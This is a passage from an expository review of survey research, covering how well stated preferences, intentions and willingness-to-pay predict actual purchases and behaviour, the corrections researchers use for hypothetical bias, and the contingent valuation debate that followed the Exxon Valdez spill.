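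Arenoe compared the forecasts with market shares from the months before each survey. A company already knows those shares and usually wants to predict the effect of a change, such as a new price. In the same proceedings, Greg Rogers and Tim Renken compared price sensitivity in four surveys about snacks, tissues and washing powder with estimates from store sales. The surveys' predictions of the change in sales were off by an average of 5 percentage points for price rises of 10 percent and 12 points for price cuts of the same size. The error for price cuts arose mostly because the surveys exaggerated how much sales would grow.

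One possible reason is that everyone in a survey sees the new price, whereas a shopper may pick up her usual crisps without noticing that another brand has become cheaper. She is more likely to notice a rise in the price of her usual brand. Rogers and Renken tried to correct the forecasts by halving the scale, so that predicted choices responded less to every difference between products. This reduced the average error for price cuts to 7 points, but the forecasts then understated the effect of price rises. A single scale cannot correct both errors if people notice rises more often than cuts.

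The sales figures are not a perfect standard either. Dick Wittink, who worked on the refrigerator study, pointed out in a comment on the two papers that regular supermarket prices rarely change much. Estimates from store sales therefore depend largely on temporary promotions, which may affect people differently from a permanent price change.

### Wrong preferences or wrong conditions

When a forecast fails, the survey may have measured preferences badly, or the researcher may have applied good measurements to the wrong conditions. Researchers can sometimes tell which by rerunning the forecast with the same measured preferences but the actual conditions.

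Wittink describes a test in which Glen Urban and John Hauser examined forecasts of the test-market shares of 25 products. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points when they used the levels of awareness and distribution that managers had planned, but by only 0.6 points when they used the levels the products actually achieved. More than half of the original error therefore came from the plans rather than the measurement of preferences.

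Applying the same correction to everyone may not be enough. Wittink gives the example of a product unknown to the customers who care most about performance. Improving its performance will do little for sales until those customers hear about it, but a survey that describes the product to everyone will predict a large gain. To forecast sales correctly, a researcher needs to know which people are aware of the product as well as how many.

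Researchers often can't tell which kind of failure has occurred. In a Dutch study that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model predicted that 59 percent of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for its high quality of care, but only 22 percent did. Most of the others went to nearby hospitals. If the patients didn't know how the hospitals compared, or went where their doctor sent them, the survey might still have been right about what well-informed patients would choose for themselves. But if they knew about the difference in quality and still preferred a shorter journey, the survey had overstated how much they valued quality. Researchers could test whether lack of information explains the failed forecast by telling a random group of patients about the difference before they choose. If those patients still picked the nearby hospitals, it could not be the explanation.

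Preferences can also change between the survey and the decision. In Singapore, models underestimated how many women would choose an epidural during childbirth and correctly predicted between 60 and 71 percent of individual decisions. A woman who has never been in labour may prefer to avoid an epidural and change her mind once she is in pain. Delay can have a similar effect without any new experience. Quaife and colleagues give the example of smokers who plan to quit later but choose a cigarette when the time comes. To fix these forecasts, researchers would have to ask people closer to the decision or find out from earlier cases how preferences tend to change. Better information about awareness or availability would not fix them.

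Corrections can also make a poor survey look better than it is if researchers choose them to fit the sales figures. Arenoe chose the amount of randomness in the simulated choices this way. The distribution correction is more convincing because Arenoe took it from separate data on which shops stocked each product.

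## How well stated intentions and attitudes predict behaviour

Instead of designing menus and estimating partworths, a company can simply ask people whether they intend to buy its product. Morwitz (2012) reports in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* that, in a 1989 study, 70 to 90 percent of market research firms' clients regularly used such questions. A typical question asks how likely you are to buy a product in the next few months and offers five answers, from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy".

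Psychologists distinguish attitudes, which are overall evaluations of something, from intentions, which are decisions to act. Many people have a favourable attitude to exercise but do not intend to do any.

### Early doubts

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. They went to about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the same businesses and asked whether they would accept Chinese guests. About half replied, and more than 90 percent of those said no.

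Their answers would have predicted almost every decision wrongly. But the person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk at the front desk. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, while the clerk saw one polite couple, often accompanied by a white American professor.

Other researchers found weak relations too. In 1937, Stephen Corey found a correlation of 0.02 between attitudes to cheating and an objective measure of cheating. (A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 that they go together perfectly.) In 1969, Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies and found that the typical correlation between attitudes and behaviour was about 0.15, so attitudes accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour (the square of the correlation). A few correlations were as high as 0.60, according to Frymier, but Wicker concluded that attitudes probably have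 little or nothing to do with what people do.

Some of that evidence came from comparisons that we would not expect to show a strong link between attitudes and behaviour. Kruglanski recounts that Wicker cited fifteen studies comparing employees' attitudes to their work with their employers' ratings of their performance, but people who love their job can still be bad at it.

### Matching the question to the act

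In *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), Ajzen and Fishbein argued that researchers had often measured the wrong attitudes. A behaviour has four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. They reviewed the research and found strong relations only when the attitude and the behaviour matched on at least the action and the target.

Suppose a shopper says, "I care about the environment." Her statement has a very broad target and no action, context or time. She could act on it by cycling to work, eating less meat or repairing her old refrigerator instead of replacing it. If she says, "I will buy this refrigerator this month," she specifies the action, target and time. We expect this second statement to predict the purchase much better than the first, even though it leaves out the context, such as the store.

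General attitudes are more useful for predicting patterns of behaviour than single acts, as *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* explains. Suppose that caring about the environment has a correlation of *r* with each of *k* environmentally friendly acts, and that the acts have a correlation of *q* with each other. If each act counts equally, the correlation between the attitude and the total is

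*kr* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*q*)

With 20 acts, *r* = 0.15 and *q* = 0.1, this gives a correlation of 0.39 between the attitude and the total. The attitude predicts each act as poorly as in Wicker's review, but it predicts the total fairly well because the reasons specific to each act partly cancel out in the sum.

Later evidence mostly supports the matching principle. Kraus's meta-analysis of 88 studies, *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (1995), found that attitudes and behaviour correlated more strongly when they were equally specific. Correlations were also higher when people reported their own behaviour, perhaps because some described it in a way that fitted their earlier answers. However, *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, a 2025 review, notes that meta-analyses of health behaviour have yet to test how much matching matters.

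Matching also limits what a statement can predict. If the manufacturer withdraws that refrigerator, the shopper's second statement is very little help in predicting which model she will buy instead, but her partworths would still apply to the other models.

### From yes or no to a probability

The answer to even a well-matched question can leave out most of what a forecaster needs. The economist F. Thomas Juster argued in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966) that people who say they intend to buy mean that the probability is high enough to make "yes" a better answer than "no". That threshold depends on the person and on the wording. Juster had made no plans for a family holiday the next summer but thought one very likely. He would say yes to a question that used the word "expect", "I don't know" to one that used "intend", and no to one that used "plan". If someone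 asked about the chances, he would say about nine in ten.

To test a survey of probabilities, Juster worked with the US Census Bureau, which already asked households whether they intended to buy a car. In July 1964, interviewers returned to some of these households a few days later and asked them to rate their prospects of buying one on a scale from 0 ("no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)") to 10 ("certain, practically certain (99 in 100)"). Six months later, they asked what the households had bought. This is how the answers to the original question compared with purchases:

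| Intention to buy a car | Households | Bought one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or probably within six months | 26 | 13 | 50% |
| Maybe or don't know, within six months | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| Some intention or don't know, within twelve months | 46 | 14 | 30% |
| No | 300 | 32 | 11% |

Households that said no were the least likely to buy, and most of them did not, but they outnumbered the others three to one and so made 32 of the 67 purchases, nearly half. Morwitz observes that people more often fail to carry out an intention than buy without one. That is true here too, since 60 of the 95 households in the first three rows did not buy.

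Some of these exceptions are impossible to foresee, since a household's car may break down or someone may get a raise. But many households that said no had still thought a purchase possible, as their answers on the probability scale showed. Of the 300 households, 180 gave themselves no chance of buying within six, twelve or twenty-four months, and 8 of them (4 percent) bought a car. The other 120 gave some chance for at least one of those periods, and 24 of them (20 percent) bought one.

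This matters most for predicting changes in demand. Suppose the economy improves and the purchase rate among the 300 households rises from 11 to 14 percent, but all of them still say no. They will buy about 9 more cars and total sales will rise by 13 percent, but the intentions survey will show no change. A probability survey could detect the improvement if these households raised their estimates.

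Juster found that stated probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation between households in car purchases as intentions did. Once he knew a household's stated probability, its stated intention added nothing to the forecast. The results for appliances such as refrigerators were less clear.

The probabilities were not accurate enough to use without adjustment. Households gave themselves an average 12 percent chance of buying a car within six months, but 17 percent bought one, even though a strike had made new cars scarce. The scale also did little to distinguish buyers from non-buyers among households that already intended to buy within six months. But there were few such households, and the strike may have disrupted their plans.

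The results also depended on how the researchers labelled the scale. In an earlier trial in Detroit, only the midpoint had a number, "about even chance (50-50)", and the points around it had vague labels such as "slightly better than even chance". Too many people chose the midpoint. When Juster and the Census Bureau gave every point a number, this excess disappeared. Another experiment used a "Plan-o-meter" card, which asked about plans instead of chances, and was no more informative than an ordinary intentions survey. *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz, 2002) also favours asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no.

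### When purchase intentions track sales

In a 1997 working paper, *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta studied the conditions under which intentions are more accurate. In the version published in 2007, they found that intentions predicted purchases better for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for non-durable ones, and over short periods than over long ones. The first two differences make sense if people can better judge whether they want a product they already know, and if they plan the purchase of a car more carefully than that of a chocolate bar.

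Two of their other findings fit the matching principle. Intentions to buy a particular brand or model predicted purchases better than intentions to buy a type of product. Intentions were also better at predicting how many people would try a product than at predicting its total sales, which depend on how often people buy it again. Intentions predicted purchases better when people were asked about several products together rather than one alone, perhaps because this reminds them of what else they could buy.

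These results are discouraging for a company with a new product, which most needs a survey. A company with an existing product can forecast sales by assuming that past trends will continue. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* compares such projections with four ways of forecasting from intentions, and finds that intentions still improved accuracy.

### The correlation between intention and behaviour

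Psychologists have measured intentions towards many kinds of behaviour besides shopping. In 2002, Paschal Sheeran combined earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour, which means that intentions account for 28 percent of the variation in behaviour (McDermott, 2016). If half of people intend to do something and half do it, a correlation of 0.53 means that about 77 percent act as they said they would, compared with the 50 percent that guessing would predict correctly.

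More recent estimates are lower. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, pooled six meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.42 between intentions and behaviour across 465 studies. In the same example, that would mean 71 percent act as they said. The correlation for attitudes was 0.30. Two meta-analyses of particular behaviours found similar correlations for intentions. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (2025) reports 0.41 for exercise, and *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* (2015) reports 0.45 for food choices.

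Correlations vary widely around these averages. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and at 0.27 among people whose intentions changed more over time. The type of attitude also matters. Whether people find a behaviour pleasant correlates at 0.30 with whether they do it, compared with 0.19 for whether they think it is beneficial. A researcher who wants to predict whether someone will go running should therefore ask whether she enjoys it before asking whether she thinks it is healthy.

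Much of this predictive power comes from people's tendency to repeat what they have done before. When researchers control for past behaviour, the correlation with future behaviour falls from 0.42 to 0.22 for intentions and from 0.30 to 0.14 for attitudes. These lower figures may understate the role of intentions and attitudes, because researchers usually measure past and future behaviour in the same way, which makes the two look more alike. Still, a company that already has its customers' purchase records should expect to learn less from their stated intentions than the simple correlation suggests.

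### Predicting behaviour and changing it

An advertiser may want to know whether a campaign that makes more people intend to buy will also make more people buy. They cannot tell from the correlation between intention and behaviour, because something else may cause both.

Suppose 100 people live next to a swimming pool and 100 live an hour away. Of those nearby, 80 intend to swim next week, compared with 20 of those far away. Whatever they intend, 70 percent of the people nearby and 20 percent of the people far away will swim. So 60 of the 100 people who intend to swim will do so (56 from nearby and 4 from far away), compared with 30 of the 100 who don't intend to. Intention predicts swimming quite well here, but persuading more people to intend to swim would not increase the number who do. This matters to an advertiser trying to change behaviour, but not to a forecaster who only needs to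 predict it.

To test whether intentions cause behaviour, researchers have to change the intentions of a randomly chosen group and see whether its behaviour changes too. Webb and Sheeran collected 47 such experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than 75 percent of the comparison group, but outscored only 64 percent of it on behaviour.

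Raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by 0.36 standard deviations. Prestwich (2015) takes this to mean that intentions control behaviour less than the correlations had suggested, but the smaller change in behaviour is not enough to show that. If a correlation of 0.53 were entirely due to the effect of intentions, we would expect behaviour to change by 0.66 × 0.53, or 0.35 standard deviations, which is almost exactly the observed change.

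Another 15 experiments that Webb and Sheeran examined provide better evidence. The treatments in these experiments raised intentions by only 0.07 standard deviations but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Treatments can evidently work in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they can do something. If the 47 successful treatments had similar side effects, only about 0.16 of their 0.36 effect on behaviour came from the additional 0.59 change in intentions. Changing intentions by one standard deviation would then change behaviour by about 0.27, or half of what the correlation of 0.53 implies. This is a rough estimate because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

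Later reviews disagree about the size of the effect. Ryan Rhodes and Lira Dickau found in 2012 that raising intentions to exercise by 0.45 standard deviations changed behaviour by only 0.15. McDermott and colleagues found that raising intentions by 0.64 standard deviations changed behaviour by 0.41 for exercise and healthy eating together.

Researchers still disagree about whether measuring intentions is enough. In 2025, Fabian Dablander and colleagues criticised a study of climate messages that measured intentions, and argued that such research must measure behaviour. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Dablander et al*, agreed that changing behaviour is a key goal but argued that motivating people to act is worthwhile in itself.

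### How asking changes behaviour

A survey can also affect the behaviour it is meant to predict. In a 2006 study by Patti Williams and colleagues, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 percent. Some students may have falsely reported exercising to be consistent with their earlier answer. But Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found in 1987, using official voting records, that people were more likely to vote if someone had asked them beforehand whether they would.

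Asking people about their intentions can also make their behaviour more predictable without changing how many of them act. Suppose 100 people are inclined to buy a computer and 100 are not. If nobody asks about their intentions, 30 of the first group and 10 of the second buy one. If a survey makes each group think about its reasons, the numbers might be 36 and 4. Total sales are 40 either way, but intentions are a much better predictor of who buys when people are surveyed. Researchers call this self-generated validity because the survey helps produce the agreement between answers and behaviour.

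It is hard to measure whether asking people about their intentions changes how well those intentions predict behaviour, because researchers don't know the intentions of people they haven't asked. Pierre Chandon, Vicki Morwitz and Werner Reinartz addressed this problem in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005). They used data from people who had taken a survey to build a model that predicted what each person had intended to buy before taking it. They then applied the model to similar people who had not taken the survey, and compared how well the predicted intentions matched later purchases in the two groups.

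Across three large field studies, the correlation between intentions and purchases was on average 58 percent higher among people who had taken the survey than among people who had not. If the correlation was 0.30 without the survey, for example, it would be about 0.47 with it, and intentions would seem to explain two and a half times as much of the variation in purchases.

Most tests of predictive validity are open to this problem because they follow up the same people who answered the questions. Juster's households had two interviews about buying a car within days of each other, and the Dutch parents answered a questionnaire about hepatitis B vaccination shortly before they were offered it. A company that surveys 1,000 people to forecast the purchases of a million others could find that its survey predicts the purchases of the 1,000 well and those of the million much less well. To check,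 it would have to predict the intentions of customers it never questioned, as Chandon and colleagues did, and compare those predictions with what the customers bought.

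## Overstated willingness to pay and the attempts to correct it

A government deciding whether to protect a wetland may want to know how much money the protection is worth to people, as well as how many support it. Contingent valuation surveys ask people what they would pay. As Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019) explain, the answers are contingent on there being a market for the good, and wetlands have no such market.

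Early surveys asked people to name the most they would pay. Researchers now usually describe a policy and a single cost, such as a $50 rise in this year's taxes, and ask whether the respondent would vote for the policy. The answer shows only whether the policy is worth more or less than $50 to that person, so researchers randomly vary the cost between respondents.

Suppose that 70 percent of people accept a cost of $10, 40 percent accept $50 and 20 percent accept $100. Then 30 percent would pay at least $10 but not $50, another 20 percent would pay at least $50 but not $100, and the last 20 percent would pay $100 or more. If everyone would pay only the minimum that fits these answers, the average is

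0.3 × $10 + 0.2 × $50 + 0.2 × $100 = $33

This is a lower bound, because we don't know how far above $100 the last group would go. If those people would pay $400 on average, the estimate would rise to $93. The problem is common. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reanalysed 120 sets of yes-or-no answers and found that 23 percent of people, on average, still said yes at or near the highest cost. In 22 percent of the comparisons between two costs, more people accepted the higher one. Statistical methods that fill these gaps with different assumptions can produce very different values from the same survey, even if people meant what they said.

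### Comparing what people say with what they pay

Researchers measure hypothetical bias by dividing the average amount people say they would pay by the average amount that they or similar people pay when real money is at stake. If the stated average is $30 and the actual average is $15, the ratio is 2.

The economist Peter Bohm published an influential comparison of stated and real willingness to pay in 1972, and results have varied since. Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein found that people consistently overstated what they would pay for hunting permits. In 1987, Mark Dickie and colleagues found that stated and real values for strawberries agreed, but two other economists later calculated from the same data that the stated values were 58 percent higher on average. In a 1994 experiment cited in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), people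 said they would pay $109 on average, but the real figure was $12.

Several meta-analyses have combined such comparisons. John List and Craig Gallet published one in 2001, and Murphy, Allen and colleagues published *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* in 2005. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) and *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) are larger. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered only private goods, such as food and cameras.

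| Meta-analysis | Data | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 58 ratios from 29 studies | about 3 | not given |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 ratios from 28 studies | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | about 2 | not given |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462 ratios from 87 studies | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 ratios from 77 studies | 1.21 | not given |

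The averages range from 1.21 to about 3, but the two medians are almost the same. A few very large ratios account for much of the disagreement between the averages. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten highest of the 83 ratios average 10.3 and raise the overall average from 1.54 to 2.60.

List and Gallet's figure also includes studies of willingness to accept, which is the least money a person would take to give something up. Murphy and colleagues point out that two of the eight willingness-to-accept ratios, both from one study, were at least 17 times as high as the average of the others. That study also used different methods to measure stated and real values, which may explain some of the gap between them. Murphy and colleagues left out willingness to accept and any study that measured the two values by different methods.

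Schmidt and Bijmolt's estimate of overstatement is low partly because of how they combined the studies. Suppose people state twice what they pay in one study and half of what they pay in another. The ordinary average of the ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which suggests overstatement even though the two errors are equal and opposite. Schmidt and Bijmolt instead averaged the logarithms of the ratios. Converting back gives 1 in this example, and the method reduces the influence of very high ratios. They also gave more weight to precise studies and dropped two ratios of about 8 and 9. By a rough calculation, including those two would raise the estimate from 21 to about 25 percent.

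The collections also differ in how many of their surveys used a correction meant to prevent the bias. Atozou and colleagues report an average ratio of 2.52 and a median of 1.58 for surveys without a correction, but 1.42 and 1.08 for those with one. People will therefore seem to exaggerate less in a collection with more corrected surveys.

The effect of the type of good is less clear. List and Gallet found more exaggeration for public goods than for private ones, as did Penn and Hu. Foster and Burrows (2017) found the opposite. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the median is 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones, so Schmidt and Bijmolt's focus on consumer goods probably explains little of why their figure is so low.

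Murphy and colleagues found that the amount people stated was the best predictor of the ratio of stated to real value. In their simplest model, a stated value of about $7 corresponds to a real value of about $4, and a stated value of about $27 to a real value of about $10. People may well exaggerate more about expensive things, but some of this pattern would appear even if they didn't, because a survey that gets unusually high answers by chance will have a high stated value and a high ratio.

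A researcher cannot safely correct a new survey by dividing its result by one of these averages. If people overstate by a factor of 1.35, the median, and the researcher divides by the mean of 2.60, the corrected figure will be about half of what they would actually pay. Murphy and colleagues could not identify what distinguished the surveys with very high ratios, so researchers cannot tell in advance when a large correction is needed.

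The real payments are an imperfect standard too, because most come from experiments in which participants know that researchers are watching. Wuyang Hu, quoted in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), thinks the twofold gap could therefore be an underestimate. The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* counts 39 studies that used choices made in a laboratory or similarly artificial setting as the standard, and only 7 that used choices from everyday life.

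### Choice-based and direct questions

Murphy and colleagues found less exaggeration when people chose between options than when they named an amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more exaggeration with indirect methods, mainly conjoint analysis, than with direct questions. These results seem to conflict, but the two teams drew the line between methods in different places:

| Type of question | Murphy and colleagues | Schmidt and Bijmolt |
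|---|---|---|
| "What is the most you would pay?" | not choice-based | direct |
| "Would you pay $20?" | choice-based | direct |
| Choosing among products with different features and prices | choice-based | indirect |

Both results can be true if yes-or-no questions produce the least exaggeration. Suppose the ratio is 1.3 for open questions, 1.1 for yes-or-no questions and 1.25 for conjoint analysis. If nine tenths of the choice-based data come from yes-or-no questions and the rest from conjoint analysis, the choice-based average is about 1.12, below the 1.3 for open questions. If the data for direct methods come equally from open and yes-or-no questions, their average is 1.2, below the 1.25 for conjoint analysis.

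Murphy and colleagues' data fit this explanation. A quarter of their ratios came from yes-or-no questions, while less common methods, such as conjoint analysis, typically contributed one to four each. Their result therefore provides very little evidence about conjoint analysis.

Schmidt and Bijmolt's result is more relevant to conjoint analysis but has its own weakness. For an ordinary consumer good, they predict that direct questions overstate real values by 9 percent and indirect methods by 19 percent. For goods that people go to great lengths to find, the figures are 28 and 40 percent. However, only 9 of their 115 real values came from an indirect method, compared with 30 of the stated values. So in at least 21 cases, they compared a stated value from an indirect method, such as conjoint analysis, with a real value from a direct one, such as an auction. Auctions and conjoint analysis might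 give different values even if both used real money. Schmidt and Bijmolt adjusted for how studies measured real values, but they had only nine indirect real values on which to base the adjustment.

Penn and Hu, whose data include public goods, found less hypothetical bias in choice experiments. The evidence for preferring yes-or-no questions to open-ended ones is therefore clearer than the evidence for or against conjoint analysis.

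### When a vote gives people a reason to be truthful

In 2007, Richard Carson and Theodore Groves offered a theoretical reason to prefer yes-or-no votes. They argued that economists should ask what a respondent stands to gain from each answer, rather than expect surveys in general to produce truthful or untruthful answers.

Suppose a new park is worth *v* dollars to a voter and would cost her *c* dollars in taxes. If voting yes raises the chance that the government builds the park by *p*, then it changes her expected position by

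*p* × (*v* − *c*)

This is positive if the park is worth more to her than it costs and negative if it is worth less. Her best answer is therefore the truthful one as long as *p* is above zero, however small. If *p* is zero, neither answer affects her, and the theory makes no prediction. The argument holds even if the survey is not binding, as long as she believes that it might influence the decision and that she would have to pay if the park went ahead.

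The argument that respondents have a reason to answer truthfully fails if payment is voluntary. A respondent who wants a park has a reason to say yes to "Would you donate $50?" even if she would never donate, because her answer may encourage a charity to start raising money for the park, and she can then leave the giving to others. Whitehead and colleagues found that 22 percent of the contingent valuation articles they examined used voluntary payments.

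New products present a similar problem. If a shopper thinks a manufacturer is using a survey to decide whether to launch a $900 refrigerator, she has a reason to say she would buy it. Saying yes makes the launch more likely, and she can still decide not to buy. She gains from the launch if the refrigerator is worth more than $900 to her, and loses nothing if it isn't. But if she thinks the manufacturer is using the survey to set the price, she may say no in the hope of a discount.

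Offering three or more options, as most choice experiments do, can also give people a reason to misrepresent their preferences. Someone who likes park A best but thinks it has no chance may vote for B to stop C. Even a second yes-or-no question at a different cost can give people such a reason, because it suggests that the cost is negotiable. And someone who expects a park advertised at $50 to end up costing $100 may truthfully vote against it, even though it is worth $70 to her.

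Atozou and colleagues found a pattern that partly fits the theory. They grouped yes-or-no questions with auctions that reward honesty when real money is involved. Compared with other methods, this group had ratios about 26 percent lower for public goods and about 21 percent higher for private goods. We would expect the higher ratios for private goods if people say yes to new products to keep their options open. But Atozou and colleagues suggest that people find auctions confusing when no money changes hands. Because they grouped the auctions with yes-or-no questions, we can't tell which explanation is right.

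The incentive can also be tiny. If the park is worth $60 to the voter and costs her $50, and her answer changes the chance of building it by 1 in 10,000, a wrong answer costs her a tenth of a cent on average. She has no reason to lie, but little reason to think hard. The theory also assumes she knows what the park is worth to her, but she may be working that out during the interview.

### Making the survey matter

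Researchers call a survey consequential if respondents believe their answers could affect what happens. They try to create this belief by telling respondents officials will see the results. A random payout in a conjoint study encourages the same belief more strongly. Some researchers also ask afterwards whether respondents believed the survey mattered, and analyse the believers separately.

Crane reports that Penn and Hu found that consequentiality removed 95 percent of the gap between stated and real payments. The evidence is thinner than this figure suggests, since only 17 of the 463 ratios that Atozou and colleagues collected came from surveys that asked about consequentiality. Separately analysing respondents who believe the survey will affect a decision can also mislead, because these respondents may value the outcome more than others do. For example, someone who badly wants a proposed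 park may find it easier to believe that the government is listening. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing whom to tell that the survey matters, but they can honestly say this only if a decision depends on it.

### Warning people that they may exaggerate

A cheaper remedy is to warn people about hypothetical bias before they answer. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor introduced this technique in 1999 and called it cheap talk, a game theory term for non-binding communication. Using a script, they told respondents that people tend to overstate what they will pay, offered reasons for this, and asked them to answer as if the payment were real.

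Crane reports that cheap talk closed 41 percent of the gap in Penn and Hu's data. Penn and Hu's later meta-analysis of 67 studies, *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), found that it lowered stated values by about 20 percent. The two figures are consistent. If people say $20 but would really pay $10, closing 41 percent of the $10 gap lowers the stated amount to $15.90, or by about 20 percent. So when the bias is this large, cheap talk typically leaves more than half of it in place.

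Studies disagree about whether a script works. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined twelve choice experiments that tested a script and published its wording. Three found it effective, four had mixed results and five found no effect. Script length does not seem to explain the difference, as one of the effective scripts had 36 words and one of the ineffective ones had 392.

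Some of the failures may have occurred because there was no bias to correct. In one of the five, a Japanese study of mandarin oranges, people's hypothetical and real choices already agreed. Penn and Hu found that cheap talk works better when the actual bias is larger. Several of the twelve studies had no group that paid real money. If a script lowers stated values by 20 percent in such a study, the researcher can't tell whether the new values are still too high or have become too low.

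Another problem is that scripts may lower answers by hinting that lower ones are better, rather than by making respondents think about their budgets. In a script from a 2025 survey about meat patties, reprinted by Xhakollari and colleagues, respondents read that 80 percent of people in an earlier study said they would buy a product but only 43 percent did. If respondents take this as a hint, those who would not have exaggerated would lower their answers too.

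### Counting only the people who are sure

The third common remedy is to ask everyone who said yes how certain they are, and to count an uncertain yes as a no. The Dutch hepatitis B study applied a similar rule to parents' answers. Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2009), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, compared a 10-point scale with a choice between "probably sure" and "definitely sure", and noted that both had eliminated the bias.

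Certainty correction reduces overstatement more than cheap talk does. In the model of Atozou and colleagues, cheap talk lowers the ratio of stated to real payments by 25 percent and certainty correction by 47 percent. A ratio of 2 would fall to 1.50 with cheap talk and 1.05 with certainty correction. Crane reports a similar effect for certainty correction, which removed 99 percent of the gap between stated and real payments.

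But a correction that works for a ratio of 2 is too strong for most surveys. The median ratio for uncorrected surveys in the same data is 1.58, and lowering it by 47 percent gives about 0.8, which would understate how much people value the good. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, also find strong evidence that the technique can overcorrect.

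The result depends on which certainty rating the researcher chooses as the cutoff. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say they would pay $20 for something, and that 32 out of 100 similar people do pay when they get the chance. Of the 60, 30 rate their certainty at 9 or 10, another 15 at 7 or 8, and the rest lower. If the researcher counts only people with ratings of 9 or more as buyers, the prediction is 30, close to the actual 32. A cutoff of 7 predicts 45. When a cutoff is chosen to fit the outcome, a fair test would apply it to other people or products.

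The rule also changes uncertain yes answers to no but leaves uncertain no answers alone, so it can only lower the estimate. It treats a person who is 70 percent sure she would pay as if she certainly wouldn't. If the ratings were accurate probabilities, adding them up, as Juster did with car purchases, would predict the number of buyers better than any cutoff.

Tests of these remedies may overstate how useful they would be in an ordinary survey. Nine studies in Murphy and colleagues' collection measured the bias with and without a correction. The corrections reduced the average ratio from 5.42 to 1.59 and the median from 2.66 to 1.18. But these studies began with far more exaggeration than usual, so they had more room to improve.

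### The dispute after the Exxon Valdez spill

Billions of dollars came to depend on the accuracy of contingent valuation after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Fishermen could document their lost income, but many Americans who would never visit the coast also cared about the damage, and no market price reflected that loss.

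After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the state of Alaska commissioned Richard Carson and colleagues to survey households across the country. They asked whether respondents would vote for a programme to prevent another such spill in the area if it meant paying a one-time tax. The median household was willing to pay about $31, or roughly $2.8 billion for the whole country. Exxon funded research by critics of the method.

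The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that had to write rules for such claims, appointed a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993 the panel concluded that contingent valuation was reliable enough to give courts a starting point for assessing damages, including losses to people who never use the place. Its demanding conditions were that researchers should interview people in person, ask them to vote on a proposal with a stated cost, remind them of their budgets and of other places they might care about, and prefer designs that lead to low estimates. NOAA also proposed halving stated values unless a researcher could justify a different correction.

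Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman rejected this approach in 1994. They argued that people's answers don't measure how much they value a coastline, which they saw as a more serious problem than exaggeration. A person who agrees to pay $31 may be expressing disapproval of oil spills, enjoying the feeling of supporting a good cause, or judging what would be best for the country. If so, halving the figure does not show how much that person values the coastline. Diamond and Hausman concluded that having no number was better than using one from such a survey.

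In 2012 Hausman called the method hopeless and thought that two more decades of research had strengthened the case against it. He named three lasting problems: people overstate what they will pay, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers change too little with the amount of the good on offer. He preferred to leave such decisions to experts and elected officials.

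Carson defended the method in the same year, arguing that many of the embarrassing results came from badly designed surveys. He also argued that when an agency weighs costs against benefits, leaving out a value because it has no market price amounts to setting it at zero. An expert who decides how much to spend on a coastline also puts a value on it, but without asking the people who will pay.

On overstatement, the evidence supports Carson's position more than Hausman's. The typical overstatement is well below the factor of 2 or 3 that critics often cite, and careful surveys can reduce it. In 2017, Foster and Burrows wrote that earlier research had not produced a reliable way to eliminate the bias, though their own data showed less of it with cheap talk and certainty correction. But nearly all of this evidence comes from goods that researchers can sell or projects to which people can donate,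 so it does not resolve Diamond and Hausman's objection, which is about values for which nobody can observe a payment.

### Whether people pay more for more

A scope test addresses that objection without requiring any payments. Researchers offer different groups different amounts of the same good and check whether those offered more say they would pay more. For example, people who value birds should say they would pay more to save many than to save a few, while people who are only expressing approval of saving birds might give the same figure for both.

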